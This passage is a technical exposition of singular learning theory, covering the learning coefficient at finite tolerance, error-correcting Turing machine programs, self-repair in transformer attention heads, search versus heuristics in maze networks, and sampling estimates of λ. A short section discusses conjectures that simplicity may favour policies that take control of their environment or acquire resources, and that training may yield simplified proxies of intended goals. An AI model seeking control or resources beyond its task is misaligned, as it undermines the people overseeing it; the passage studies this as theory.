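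The loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small, illustrates the definition of λ(ε), the learning coefficient at tolerance ε. With c = 0.001, the loss is 10⁻⁶w² + w⁴. Its ordinary λ is ½, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But at tolerances well above 10⁻¹², the fourth power dominates and λ(ε) is about ¼. It is 0.36 at 10⁻¹² and very close to ½ at 10⁻¹⁶. A researcher who cares about tolerances near 10⁻⁴ can therefore treat this loss as if the quadratic term were absent.

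Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count and measure it using the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss. If the loss is quadratic in every direction, 2λ(ε) is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by ε, so it agrees with a count of near-zero eigenvalues that uses the same threshold. Unlike that count, it also counts a direction as a suitable fraction of a parameter when the loss rises along it as a fourth or higher power.

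Lau and colleagues mention a similar quantity, the learning capacity of Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, which can be viewed as the learning coefficient at a finite number of examples. Chen and colleagues found that the learning capacity levels off when the number of examples is very small or very large, with a sharp transition in between.

Using a coefficient for each tolerance solves only part of the problem, because it measures how fast the volume shrinks, not the volume itself. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, λ(ε) is ½ for 10⁻⁶x² and ¼ for x⁴, so x⁴ still counts as more degenerate. But 10⁻⁶x² has ten times the volume at that tolerance, because its volume only began to shrink once the tolerance fell below 10⁻⁶.

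Each halving of the tolerance requires about λ(ε) more bits, so the total number of bits needed to reach a given tolerance is the sum of λ(ε) over all the halvings before it. To reach 10⁻⁸, x⁴ takes a quarter of a bit for each of about 27 halvings, or 6.6 bits. The shallow quadratic takes no bits for the first 20 or so halvings and half a bit for each of the remaining 6.6, or 3.3 bits in total. Comparing two solutions at one tolerance therefore requires their λ(ε) at every coarser tolerance as well, or a direct estimate of the volume.

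*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume around a trained network. The method can use the KL divergence between the original and altered networks' outputs instead of the loss, so it also works for networks that haven't reached a minimum. The drawback is that volume, unlike λ, depends on the coordinates and on the range or prior chosen for the parameters.

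## Error-correcting programs, whose used parameters cost less

In a minimally singular solution, every used parameter adds one half to the learning coefficient λ. A used parameter can add much less if the solution corrects errors in it. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, work this out for simple computer programs, where one can list every possible error and trace its effect by hand. In their model, a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter one that gives the same answers, even though the longer program leaves fewer parameters free.

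### Programs with misreadings

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of symbols, following a fixed table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and its three entries give the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal Turing machine takes any such table as input and carries out its rules, so the table is its program.

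In Murfet and Troiani's model, the universal machine sometimes misreads an entry. The parameters are the probabilities of these misreadings, one for each wrong value an entry could have. They are all zero for a program free of misreadings. Three symbols and two states give six rules. Each rule has two possible wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions, so the model has 30 parameters.

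All programs with the same symbols and states have the same number of parameters. A program is short if it leaves many entries unused, and the misreading probabilities for those entries are free.

The universal machine reads an entry again each time it needs it, so a wrong reading can be followed by a correct one. This independence makes error correction possible.

The program runs for a fixed number of steps on each of a finite set of inputs and then answers yes or no. If p is the probability of a wrong answer on a given input, the loss near a correct program behaves like the average of p² over the inputs. The square comes from assuming that both the data and the model's predictions contain a little random noise. Without the noise, the KL divergence for each input would be −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small.

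### The cost of one misreading

Suppose the universal machine can misread only one entry, in only one way, with probability w at each reading. Suppose also that the program still gives the right answer on every input after up to s misreadings. The effect on λ follows in four steps:

1. A wrong answer requires at least s + 1 misreadings in the same run.
2. The readings are independent, so any particular s + 1 of them all go wrong with probability w^(s+1). The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most a constant times w^(s+1).
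3. The loss behaves like the square of that probability, so it is at most a constant times w^(2s+2).
4. The loss stays below ε as long as w is below a constant times ε^(1/(2s+2)). So λ is at most 1/(2s+2), and it equals this value if some set of s + 1 misreadings does produce a wrong answer.

Without any error correction, s is 0 and the parameter adds the usual ½ to the learning coefficient. It adds at most ¼ if the program tolerates one misreading and at most ⅙ if it tolerates two.

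Murfet's first sketch of the argument, in 2024, gave the weaker limit 1/(s+2) because it showed only that the loss has no terms up to the power s + 1. The same calculation shows that the probability of a wrong answer has no terms up to the power s, and squaring that probability gives the sharper limit. For one misreading, the sharper limit is ¼ and the weaker one is ⅓.

Murfet and Troiani prove the sharper limit for any number of parameters. Choose a set of d misreading probabilities and hold all the others at zero. If the program gives the right answer after any combination of up to C of the allowed misreadings, then

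λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

This is the learning coefficient of the restricted model, in which only those d probabilities can vary. The limit holds because the loss has no terms of degree lower than 2(C + 1), so it stays below ε wherever all d probabilities are below a constant times ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The volume of that region is proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))).

The restriction is necessary because no program can correct every misreading. If the machine misreads the next state on its final step, no later step can correct the error. If all misreadings are allowed, C is therefore 0 and the formula gives only the familiar limit of d/2.

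*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that reaches the limit exactly. It starts in a "reject" state and should switch permanently to "accept" when it reads its first A, but each time it reads an A in the reject state, it fails to switch with probability w. It runs for T steps on strings of one to T As, and reading a blank after a shorter string always sends it to "accept". It can therefore give a wrong answer only on the string of T As, where it must fail to switch T times in a row, which has probability w^T. The loss is proportional to w^(2T), so λ is 1/(2T).

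For T = 10, λ is only 0.05. If all ten strings are equally common, w can be as high as 0.71 before the loss exceeds 0.0001. The Hessian is zero, but w is not a free parameter.

Snikkers and colleagues then add four parameters for writing the wrong symbol. These really are free, because the head always moves right, so it never returns to what it wrote. They distinguish these parameters from w using susceptibility, which measures how the expected loss along a parameter changes when one input becomes slightly more common. Susceptibility is zero for the four free parameters and nonzero for w.

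### A majority vote

The simplest way to correct errors is to repeat a computation and take a vote. John von Neumann proposed this in the 1950s for building reliable computers from unreliable parts. Suppose a program reads one entry three times and uses the value it reads most often. It goes wrong if it misreads the entry two or three times. The probability of this is 3w²(1 − w) + w³, or 3w² − 2w³. For small w, the loss is about 9w⁴, so λ is ¼.

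The table compares programs that read the entry once, three times and five times. The last two columns give the highest misreading probability that keeps the loss, p², below each tolerance.

| Readings | Misreadings corrected | λ | Highest w, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Highest w, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | ¼ | 0.059 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 2 | ⅙ | 0.106 | 0.022 |

After a million examples, with a uniform prior, the program that takes three readings has about 19 times the posterior weight of the program that takes one. Both programs use the same entry and give the same answer when no errors occur.

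This calculation leaves out the instructions for holding the vote, which also take up entries. Suppose a short program uses 100 parameters, each of which adds the full ½ to λ, so its λ is 50. A longer program runs the same instructions three times and takes a vote, which uses 20 more, unprotected parameters. A wrong answer now requires either one misreading among the 20 or two among the 100. The loss therefore stays below ε while the 20 are below a constant times √ε and the 100 are below a constant times ε^¼. The longer program's λ is at most 20 × ½ + 100 × ¼ = 35.

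The longer program has 20 fewer free parameters, but its λ is lower by at least 15. After a million examples, that difference in λ multiplies its posterior weight relative to the shorter program by about 10⁹⁰, ignoring constant factors. By the same arithmetic, a three-way vote lowers λ whenever it needs fewer than half as many parameters as it protects, whereas counting free parameters would always favour the program without the vote.

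### Influence functions and the Hessian

Murfet and Troiani also show how the Hessian reflects a program's structure. For each possible misreading i and each input x, they define an influence function gᵢ(x), which counts the readings at which misreading i would produce the wrong answer if it were the only error in the run. The Hessian's entry in row i and column j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs.

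For example, suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two classes and then uses separate rules for each class. A misreading in the rules for one class can't affect the output for an input in the other. The product gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is therefore zero for every input when i and j belong to the rules for different classes, and so is the corresponding entry of the Hessian.

The Hessian has no zero eigenvalues exactly when the influence functions are linearly independent, that is, when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This fails if a misreading by itself has no effect on the answers, or if several misreadings affect the answers on the same inputs in the same proportions.

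Each influence function has one value per input, so the Hessian can't have more positive eigenvalues than there are inputs. This corresponds to Hebbar's limit, that each training example removes at most one free dimension.

### The detectA machine

Murfet and Troiani calculate the influence functions for a machine called detectA, which accepts strings of As and Bs that contain at least one A. It starts in the "reject" state and moves right past any Bs. When it reaches an A, it switches to "accept" and stops moving. Its three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states give it 30 parameters. They run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

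Of the 30 misreadings, 24 can't change an answer on their own. Many of these affect what the machine writes on a square, which doesn't matter if it never reads that square again. Others belong to rules that the machine doesn't normally use. The table gives the influence functions of the remaining six.

| Rule | Misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, in "reject" | "accept" for "reject" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
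| A, in "reject" | "reject" for "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, in "accept" | "reject" for "accept" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, in "reject" | "accept" for "reject" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, in "reject" | "stay" for "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, in "reject" | "left" for "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these misreadings can affect only the answer for BA, so their influence functions are multiples of one another. That leaves four independent functions, so the Hessian has four positive eigenvalues and 26 zero eigenvalues, which Murfet and Troiani call remarkable. But with only six inputs, the Hessian of any program in this model would have at least 24 zero eigenvalues.

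The 26 zeros also overstate the machine's degeneracy. Two of them correspond to making one misreading more likely and another less likely, so that their effects on BA cancel. But all the misreading probabilities are already zero at the correct program and can't be negative, so these two directions lead out of the parameter space, as Murfet and Troiani note. Within that space, the loss rises quadratically as any of the six probabilities in the table increases.

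The other 24 parameters aren't all free either, because two misreadings that are harmless separately can cause an error together. On the input A, for example, the machine might write a B over the A in its first step and then misread the rule for a B in the "accept" state, which sends it back to "reject".

The limit for error-correcting programs applies to these 24 parameters, with C = 1. If only they can vary, λ is at most 24/4, or 6. If all 30 parameters can vary, the reasoning used for the voting program shows that λ is between 3 and 9, because the six in the table contribute one half each, or 3 in total, and the other 24 add between 0 and 6. By comparison, half the number of parameters is 15, and half the number of positive eigenvalues is 2.

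### The choice of computer and the cost in time

These results depend on how the universal machine runs the program. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a universal machine with a built-in table of answers for part of a program. The machine can skip that part, so the structure of that part doesn't affect the loss. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. No comparable theorem is known for λ, and Murfet and Troiani don't claim that their way of introducing errors is the only natural one.

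If the assumed noise in the outputs is very small, the loss behaves like p² only at even smaller tolerances, and like p above them. At these larger tolerances, a parameter with s corrected misreadings adds 1/(s+1) to the effective learning coefficient instead of 1/(2s+2). Error correction still reduces the parameter's contribution by the same factor, but a learner would need a very large number of examples before the exact values of λ applied.

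Error correction also takes time, since running a program three times and voting on the result takes more than three times as long as running it once. The model compares programs over a fixed number of steps, so a program that barely finishes in time can't use this method. A network with a fixed number of layers has a similar constraint, the kind Vendrov emphasised.

### Do neural networks correct errors?

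This argument may not carry over from programs to neural networks. In the Turing machine model, a misreading can affect one reading and not the next, but changing a network's weight changes it everywhere the network uses it, so reading the same weight three times would give three identical errors. A network would need separate copies of the weight, and even these don't always help. For example, if the output is the average of three weights and the correct value is 1, the loss is the squared difference between the average and 1, and λ is ½. A network that uses one weight and leaves two free has the same λ.

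Weights that multiply one another come closer to error correction. In the tanh network, when a spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, the output changes only if both weights change. The lowest-order term in the loss is therefore fourth order in the weights, and λ is at most a quarter of the number of weights, by the argument for C = 1. The true value can be much lower, as it was with 100 spare units.

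The results for Turing machines concern a Bayesian learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent on neural networks also favors solutions that correct errors. Murfet has suggested that "backup heads" in transformers may be an example of such error correction. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. In the small language model GPT-2, certain heads help to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" by copying the name Anna. If researchers disable these heads, the backup heads partly take over.

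*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this effect for one backup head. The head's direct contribution to the model's preference for the correct name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main heads were removed, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero. In a larger model, Pythia-1B, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete backup for many heads in the later layers.

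These components may not be detecting or correcting errors. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that some of the apparent repair in GPT-2 comes from "negative" heads, which work differently from the backup heads. They normally lower the score of the name that the other heads raise, and lower it less when those heads are missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that constant opposition of this kind explains self-repair more generally. They varied a signal's strength, rather than simply deleting it, in four larger language models and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

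A proportional response of this kind doesn't lower λ. Suppose a later component cancels 70% of any change in a signal. The remaining effect is 30% as large, so the loss rises 9% as much, but it still rises quadratically. The low-loss volume is about 3.3 times as large at every small tolerance, so λ is still ½. To lower λ, the network would have to cancel small changes completely to first order, as a majority vote does.

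Disabling a head is also a much larger change than the small ones that λ describes. A more direct test would change the main heads' weights by gradually increasing amounts and measure whether the loss rises quadratically or more slowly.

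## A general optimizer and a collection of heuristics under each measure

A search that leaves more parameters free than a collection of heuristics does can still have the higher learning coefficient λ. Which of the two maze networks has the higher λ depends on how much each used parameter adds to it.

### Forty parameters against a hundred

Suppose that both networks have the same loss and 200 parameters each. The search uses 40 parameters and leaves 160 free, while the heuristics use 100 and leave 100 free. These made-up numbers assume, for the sake of argument, that search is more compact.

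Suppose also that the excess loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each used parameter. Each parameter w then adds ½ to λ if its term rises as w², ¼ for w⁴ and ⅙ for w⁶.

| Search's loss rises as | Heuristics' loss rises as | λ, search | λ, heuristics | Lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w² | 20 | 50 | Search |
| w² | w⁴ | 20 | 25 | Search |
| w² | w⁶ | 20 | 16.7 | Heuristics |
| w⁴ | w⁶ | 10 | 16.7 | Search |

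The search has more free parameters in every case. It also has the lower λ, except when its loss rises quadratically and the heuristics' loss rises as the sixth power. If the search can correct some of its own errors, so that its loss rises as the fourth power instead of quadratically, it again has the lower λ.

The heuristics use 2.5 times as many parameters as the search, so to have the lower learning coefficient, their parameters must each add less than 0.4 times as much to it, on average, as the search's do. If the loss rises quadratically in the search's parameters, a fourth-power rise in every heuristic parameter isn't enough. If the loss rises as the sixth power in some heuristic parameters and quadratically in the rest, more than 90 of the 100 must be sixth-power.

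Even then, the steepness of the loss can matter more than λ at a realistic tolerance. Suppose every parameter ranges from −1 to 1 and every term has a coefficient of 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, heuristics with a sixth-power loss have about 10¹⁶ times the low-loss volume of a search with a quadratic loss. But if the search's terms were 0.15w² instead of w², the two volumes would be about equal.

### What changes the power and what changes only the steepness

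Several features of the two networks could affect how their loss rises. The table gives a simple model of each, with one parameter per rule. Murfet and Troiani studied Turing machines, so applying their reasoning to maze networks is an extrapolation.

| Feature | Excess loss | Free dimensions | Added to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation routine used in every maze | w² | 0 of 1 | ½ |
| Rule used in 1% of mazes | 0.01w² | 0 of 1 | ½ |
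| Three rules, any one of which is enough | a²b²c² | 2 of 3 | ½ |
| Three rules that vote | a²b² + b²c² + c²a² | 1 of 3 | ¾ |
| Random wrong moves, of which one is harmless | w⁴ | 0 of 1 | ¼ |
| Random wrong moves that each cost a little time | 0.04w² | 0 of 1 | ½ |

A search that judges every plan with the same evaluation routine depends on that routine in every maze, while a heuristic rule may apply to only 1% of mazes. A fault in such a rule raises the average loss by only a hundredth as much, so the rule's parameter can move ten times as far before the loss reaches a given tolerance. This doesn't change λ, but it greatly increases the heuristics' volume. If all the losses are quadratic and each heuristic parameter matters in 1% of mazes, the search's advantage in volume at a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from a factor of about 10¹⁶⁹ to about 10⁶⁹.

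If three heuristics overlap completely, any one of them is enough to choose the right step, and the network goes wrong only when all three fail. Their three parameters together add ½ to λ, as much as one parameter would add alone. Two of the three are also free, because changing them has no effect while the remaining heuristic is intact. If 99 of the 100 heuristic parameters form groups like this, the heuristics have a λ of 17 and 166 free dimensions, compared with 20 and 160 for the search. The heuristics are then more degenerate than the search by both measures, so complete overlap doesn't make the measures rank the two differently.

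A majority vote is less effective. A network that follows the majority of three rules goes wrong when two of them fail, and the three rules' parameters together add ¾ to λ. A single rule would add only ½ and leave the other two parameters unused.

The loss can rise as the fourth or sixth power of a single parameter only if the errors that parameter causes occur independently, as a Turing machine's misreadings do. This can happen when a network samples its moves from a probability distribution, as many networks trained by reinforcement learning do. Suppose that changing a weight by w gives each move a probability w² of being wrong. If the traveller still reaches the exit after one wrong move but not after two, the probability of failure is proportional to w⁴. If it still reaches the exit after two wrong moves but not after three, the probability is proportional to w⁶.

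The loss remains quadratic unless the recovery leaves the reward unchanged. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. In some of their runs, each extra move reduced the reward by 2%. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two moves, which reduces the reward by about 4%, whereas a step that ended the episode would lose all of it. Recovery therefore makes the loss about 25 times less steep, but λ stays the same. If this applied to all 40 of the search's parameters, its low-loss volume would still grow by a factor of about 10²⁸.

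A search can also recover from some errors without planning again. It might use a rough distance estimate to decide which paths to explore and an evaluation routine to check them. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the search explores some useless paths but still returns the same route, provided it has enough time. The estimate's parameters are then free over some range, and both measures account for this freedom. A faulty evaluation routine is more serious, because planning again would apply the same faulty standard.

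A maze that allows some wrong moves lowers λ for both networks. If both can make one wrong move and still succeed, λ is 10 for the search and 25 for the heuristics, so the search still has the lower λ. The heuristics would have the lower λ only if they could recover from more wrong moves than the search can. The opposite seems more likely, because a search can plan from any square, whereas the rules may fail on squares that the traveller rarely visits.

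The search would probably not correct every error, though. Murfet and Troiani note that simple voting schemes may help when the correcting mechanism is protected, but a search's evaluation routine may not be protected. If the heuristics' loss rises as the sixth power and each of the search's protected parameters contributes ¼ to λ, the search still has the lower λ as long as no more than 26 of its 40 parameters contribute the full ½.

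### Control over the environment

Murfet has conjectured that by taking control of its environment, a policy can gain a kind of error correction. This would let the policy be simpler and have lower free energy, which might connect a low learning coefficient λ to goal-directedness.

For example, a robot that carries parts across a cluttered floor could learn to steer around every obstacle, or it could learn to clear the floor first, which would give it room to correct small steering errors. Suppose steering uses 60 parameters, each of which adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ on a cluttered floor and ¼ on a clear one. Clearing the floor uses ten more parameters, which add ½ each. Clearing the floor first therefore takes more parameters but lowers λ from 30 to 20.

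The step from control to goal-directedness is less certain. A low λ favours any behaviour that makes mistakes less harmful, whether or not it involves planning. The robot could benefit similarly from habitually using the widest aisle. The conjecture supports search most strongly where the way to gain control varies from case to case, so no fixed habit would work.

Elliott and colleagues describe another way simplicity could favour control. When an agent trains in many environments, the best policy may recognise each one and tailor its actions to it. But acquiring resources or control helps in many environments, and a single policy that does this everywhere may be simpler than many tailored ones. A Bayesian learner might then prefer the control-seeking policy even if it earned slightly less reward. This argument relies on compactness rather than error correction. Their experiment doesn't test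 it, because the mouse could control only its own position.

### When one network is more accurate

If the two networks have different losses, the amount of data determines which one a Bayesian learner prefers. Suppose the search's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, but its λ is higher by 10. After n examples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.001n relative to the heuristics, while the higher λ raises it by 10 log n. These effects balance at about 117,000 examples, where n/log n is 10,000. The learner prefers the heuristics below that number and the search above it.

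The change is abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring constants, the heuristics have about 4 million times the weight of the search at 100,000 examples, but at 150,000 the search has about 20 trillion times the weight of the heuristics.

The crossover depends strongly on the difference in loss. It would come at about 9,100 examples if the search's loss were lower by 0.01 instead of 0.001, and at about 1.4 million if the loss were lower by only 0.0001. The crossover also depends on steepness. With the original difference of 0.001, it moves from 117,000 to about 166,000 examples if the search uses 40 parameters and its loss is ten times as steep in each of them.

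Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same tradeoff to explain how training could produce a simplified version of what its designers wanted. They argue that a heuristic that meets a specification on most training inputs can use fewer effective parameters than a solution that has adopted the intended objective. This is compatible with the premise that search is more compact than heuristics, because Wentworth's argument is about heuristics that match a search on the whole task. Heuristics that may sometimes fail can be much simpler.

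In the 200-parameter example, cutting the collection of heuristics down to 30 parameters would give it a λ of 15 with a quadratic loss, compared with 20 for the search. If its loss were 0.01 higher than the search's, a Bayesian learner would still prefer the smaller collection until it had seen about 4,200 examples. Murfet and Troiani similarly argue that, with a small or moderate amount of data, a program that gives some wrong answers can have more posterior weight than a correct one if its λ is low enough.

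Elliott and colleagues extend the tradeoff to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average, and let n count episodes instead of examples. If δλ is the difference in λ and δG the difference in regret, the crossover comes when n/log n equals δλ/δG.

The proof concerns an idealised Bayesian learner and assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This assumption holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the formula also needs a condition on how much the regret estimates vary.

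### Varied training data

More varied training data can make specialised heuristics less accurate and raise their λ. Elliott and colleagues studied the effect on accuracy by placing the cheese anywhere on the grid with probability α, and in the top-left corner otherwise.

When the cheese is always in the corner, networks learn to go to the corner even if someone later moves the cheese. When its position is always random, training does not favor going to the corner. For values of α between these two extremes, training often went through three stages. The network first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on a shortest route. Finally, it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated λ rose at each change, from about 28 to 126 to 329 in one set of runs.

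The corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies do equally well when the cheese is in the corner, so the difference in their regret comes only from the other episodes and is proportional to α. If the difference in λ stays the same, doubling α roughly halves the number of episodes a Bayesian learner needs before it prefers the cheese-seeking policy.

The experiments are consistent with this. Among runs that reached the corner-seeking stage, each increase of 0.1 in α delayed it by about 69 training steps. When each extra move reduced the reward by only 1% and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped that stage. However, going to the cheese on an open grid doesn't require planning, so the experiment compares a general goal with a narrower one rather than a search with a collection of heuristics.

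Variety can also increase the number of rules a collection needs. Suppose each kind of maze requires ten heuristic parameters of its own, while the search handles every kind with the same 40 parameters and a quadratic loss. If the heuristics' loss is also quadratic, each kind of maze adds 5 to their λ, and the search has the lower λ once there are more than four kinds. If the heuristics' loss rises as the fourth power, the threshold is eight kinds, and if it rises as the sixth power, the threshold is twelve. Error correction therefore raises the threshold, but the search still has the lower λ once there are enough kinds of maze.

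Error correction can fail to lower λ if even a few mazes allow no mistakes. If the traveller can still succeed after two wrong moves in most mazes, but after none in one maze in 10,000, the loss is roughly w⁶ + 0.0001w². The parameter then adds ½ to λ instead of ⅙. At loss tolerances well above one millionth, though, the quadratic term is negligible.

If a solution is already optimal on every kind of maze, changing how often each kind appears, without adding or removing kinds, doesn't affect λ because it changes only the steepness of the loss.

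Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the policy helps determine the data. If every episode starts from the same square, a competent traveller visits only the squares along its route. The parameters for any separate rules covering the other squares are then free, while the search still uses the same parameters. Starting episodes from random squares removes this advantage of the heuristics.

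Experiments on in-context learning, where a transformer has to infer a task from examples in its input, provide related evidence. The transformer can memorise the tasks it saw in training or learn a general method that also works for new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that training on a greater variety of tasks consistently moved transformers from memorising to generalising. The tasks included linear regression and predicting draws from urns.

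*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates how much variety this takes. Its transformers learned from sequences generated by a fixed number of random processes. With more than about 256 processes, the transformers could memorise only some of them, and an extrapolation suggests they would memorise none above about 5,000.

In these experiments, the general solution can be simpler but less accurate. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains its results as a tradeoff between loss and λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the transformers as first approaching the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moving to the memorising one. Memorising improves accuracy here because a few examples don't fully identify the task, so it helps to know which tasks are possible. In contrast,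 a picture of a maze contains everything needed to solve it, so a search that already finds the best route gains no accuracy from memorising the training mazes.

More data can also favour the less demanding of two rules. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied small transformers that had to decide whether the parentheses in a string were correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses.

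Wang and Murfet added more strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised the estimated λ of networks that checked the nesting and hardly changed it for networks that counted parentheses. All 100 networks they then trained on this data learned to count.

They also tried to favour nesting by adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. They expected this to raise λ for the counting rule, but the estimated λ fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. The networks still shifted towards nesting, and their average accuracy on the left-out strings rose from 31.0% to 49.7%.

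Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction may have failed because it relied on an approximation for very small changes in the data. The fall in λ is also surprising in theory, because adding examples that a solution already handles perfectly can only increase the excess loss around it, so its exact λ can't fall. The estimates therefore probably reflect how the loss behaves at a particular tolerance, rather than in the limit that defines λ.

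## Estimates of the learning coefficient in trained networks

Most of the evidence about λ in real networks, including the estimates for the mouse and parenthesis networks, comes from a sampling method that Lau and colleagues developed. It randomly moves the parameters around a solution and measures how much the loss rises.

### Sampling around a solution

The method has four steps:

1. Start at the trained parameters and record the training loss there.
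2. Change the parameters slightly. Each change combines a move down the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, a pull back towards the starting point (the tether), and random noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing from its starting value.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the starting loss, and multiply the result by n/log n, where n is the number of examples.

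With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400. If the noise raises the average loss by 0.001, the estimated λ is about 72.

Multiplying by nβ in step 4 gives λ because the noisy steps, ignoring the tether, visit a parameter setting w with probability proportional to e^(−nβLₙ(w)), where β is 1/log n. For the loss w², this distribution is a bell curve centered at zero, so the average of w² is its variance, 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the correct λ. For w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼. In general, if the volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). A free parameter adds nothing to this average, because moving it doesn't raise the loss.

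β is an inverse temperature, so a lower β lets the sampler reach points with higher loss. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average of nLₙ(w) then matches the free energy to leading order. Subtracting nLₙ at the minimum leaves λ log n, and dividing by log n leaves λ.

### What the settings do

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Tether strength, γ | The sampler may drift to parameters with a lower loss, and the estimate can even be negative | The tether outweighs the loss, and the estimate says little about the solution |
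| Step size | The sampler hardly leaves the solution, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or meaningless |
| Temperature, 1/β | Accidents of the particular training examples matter more | The estimate describes larger loss tolerances |
| Number of steps | The loss is still climbing, and the estimate is too low | The only cost is computing time |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They choose it by calculating how often a stricter sampler, which checks each step for numerical error, would accept the steps, and they aim for an average acceptance rate of 90–95%. A lower rate means there is too much numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

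The tether also reduces how much shallow directions add to the estimate. Suppose the excess loss along one direction is aw². Without a tether, this direction adds ½ however small a is, provided the sampler runs for long enough. With a tether of strength γ, it adds only ¼ when a equals γ/(2nβ), and less when a is smaller. With a million examples, this value of a is about 0.000007 at γ = 1 and about 0.0007 at γ = 100. For quadratic directions, the estimator therefore resembles a count of near-zero eigenvalues with a gradual threshold.

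Temperature determines the tolerance at which the sampler measures λ, because the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits and obtained estimates of about 1,000 for λ. With 60,000 training images and the standard temperature, this means that the sampler raised the loss by an average of 0.18 per image, which is far from the limit of zero tolerance that defines λ.

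For these reasons, researchers usually compare estimates made with the same settings rather than treat one estimate as a network's true λ. Such comparisons can still be unfair. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network leaves λ unchanged but makes the loss much steeper in some directions and shallower in others, so a single step size works poorly. In one test, Lau and colleagues solved this problem by giving each layer its own step size, and the estimate stayed the same as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to set the step sizes by hand using the scaling factor, which isn't known for an ordinary trained network.

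### Checks against known values

The largest check uses deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and gave about half of the weight matrices a reduced rank. They tuned the sampler separately for each size range and ran it for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping the last 10%. The estimates closely followed the exact values over the whole range. They were about as accurate at minima found by gradient descent as at the parameters used to generate the data.

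This is strong evidence that the method works at scale, but only for one kind of degeneracy. Free dimensions alone determine λ in a linear network, so an estimate that matches the true λ shows that the sampler accounts for them correctly. It doesn't show that the sampler can account for directions in which the loss rises as a fourth or sixth power, which is where λ differs from a count of free dimensions. The evidence for that comes from much smaller examples, including the earlier two-parameter example of the point and the line.

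Lau and colleagues also compared their sampler with a slower one that uses every example at each step and corrects its numerical errors. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The agreement suggests that using small batches has little effect on the estimates, although it can't show that either estimate equals the true λ.

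Lakkapragada (2025) found less close agreement between estimated and exact values in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, for which the exact λ is 100r − 0.5r². The best-fitting curve for his estimates included the terms 87.3r and −0.43r², whose coefficients are about 13–14% too small in magnitude.

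In another experiment, he fitted 500 examples with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. Every coefficient of a polynomial affects its output, so λ should be about half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further when he restricted the inputs to a narrower interval.

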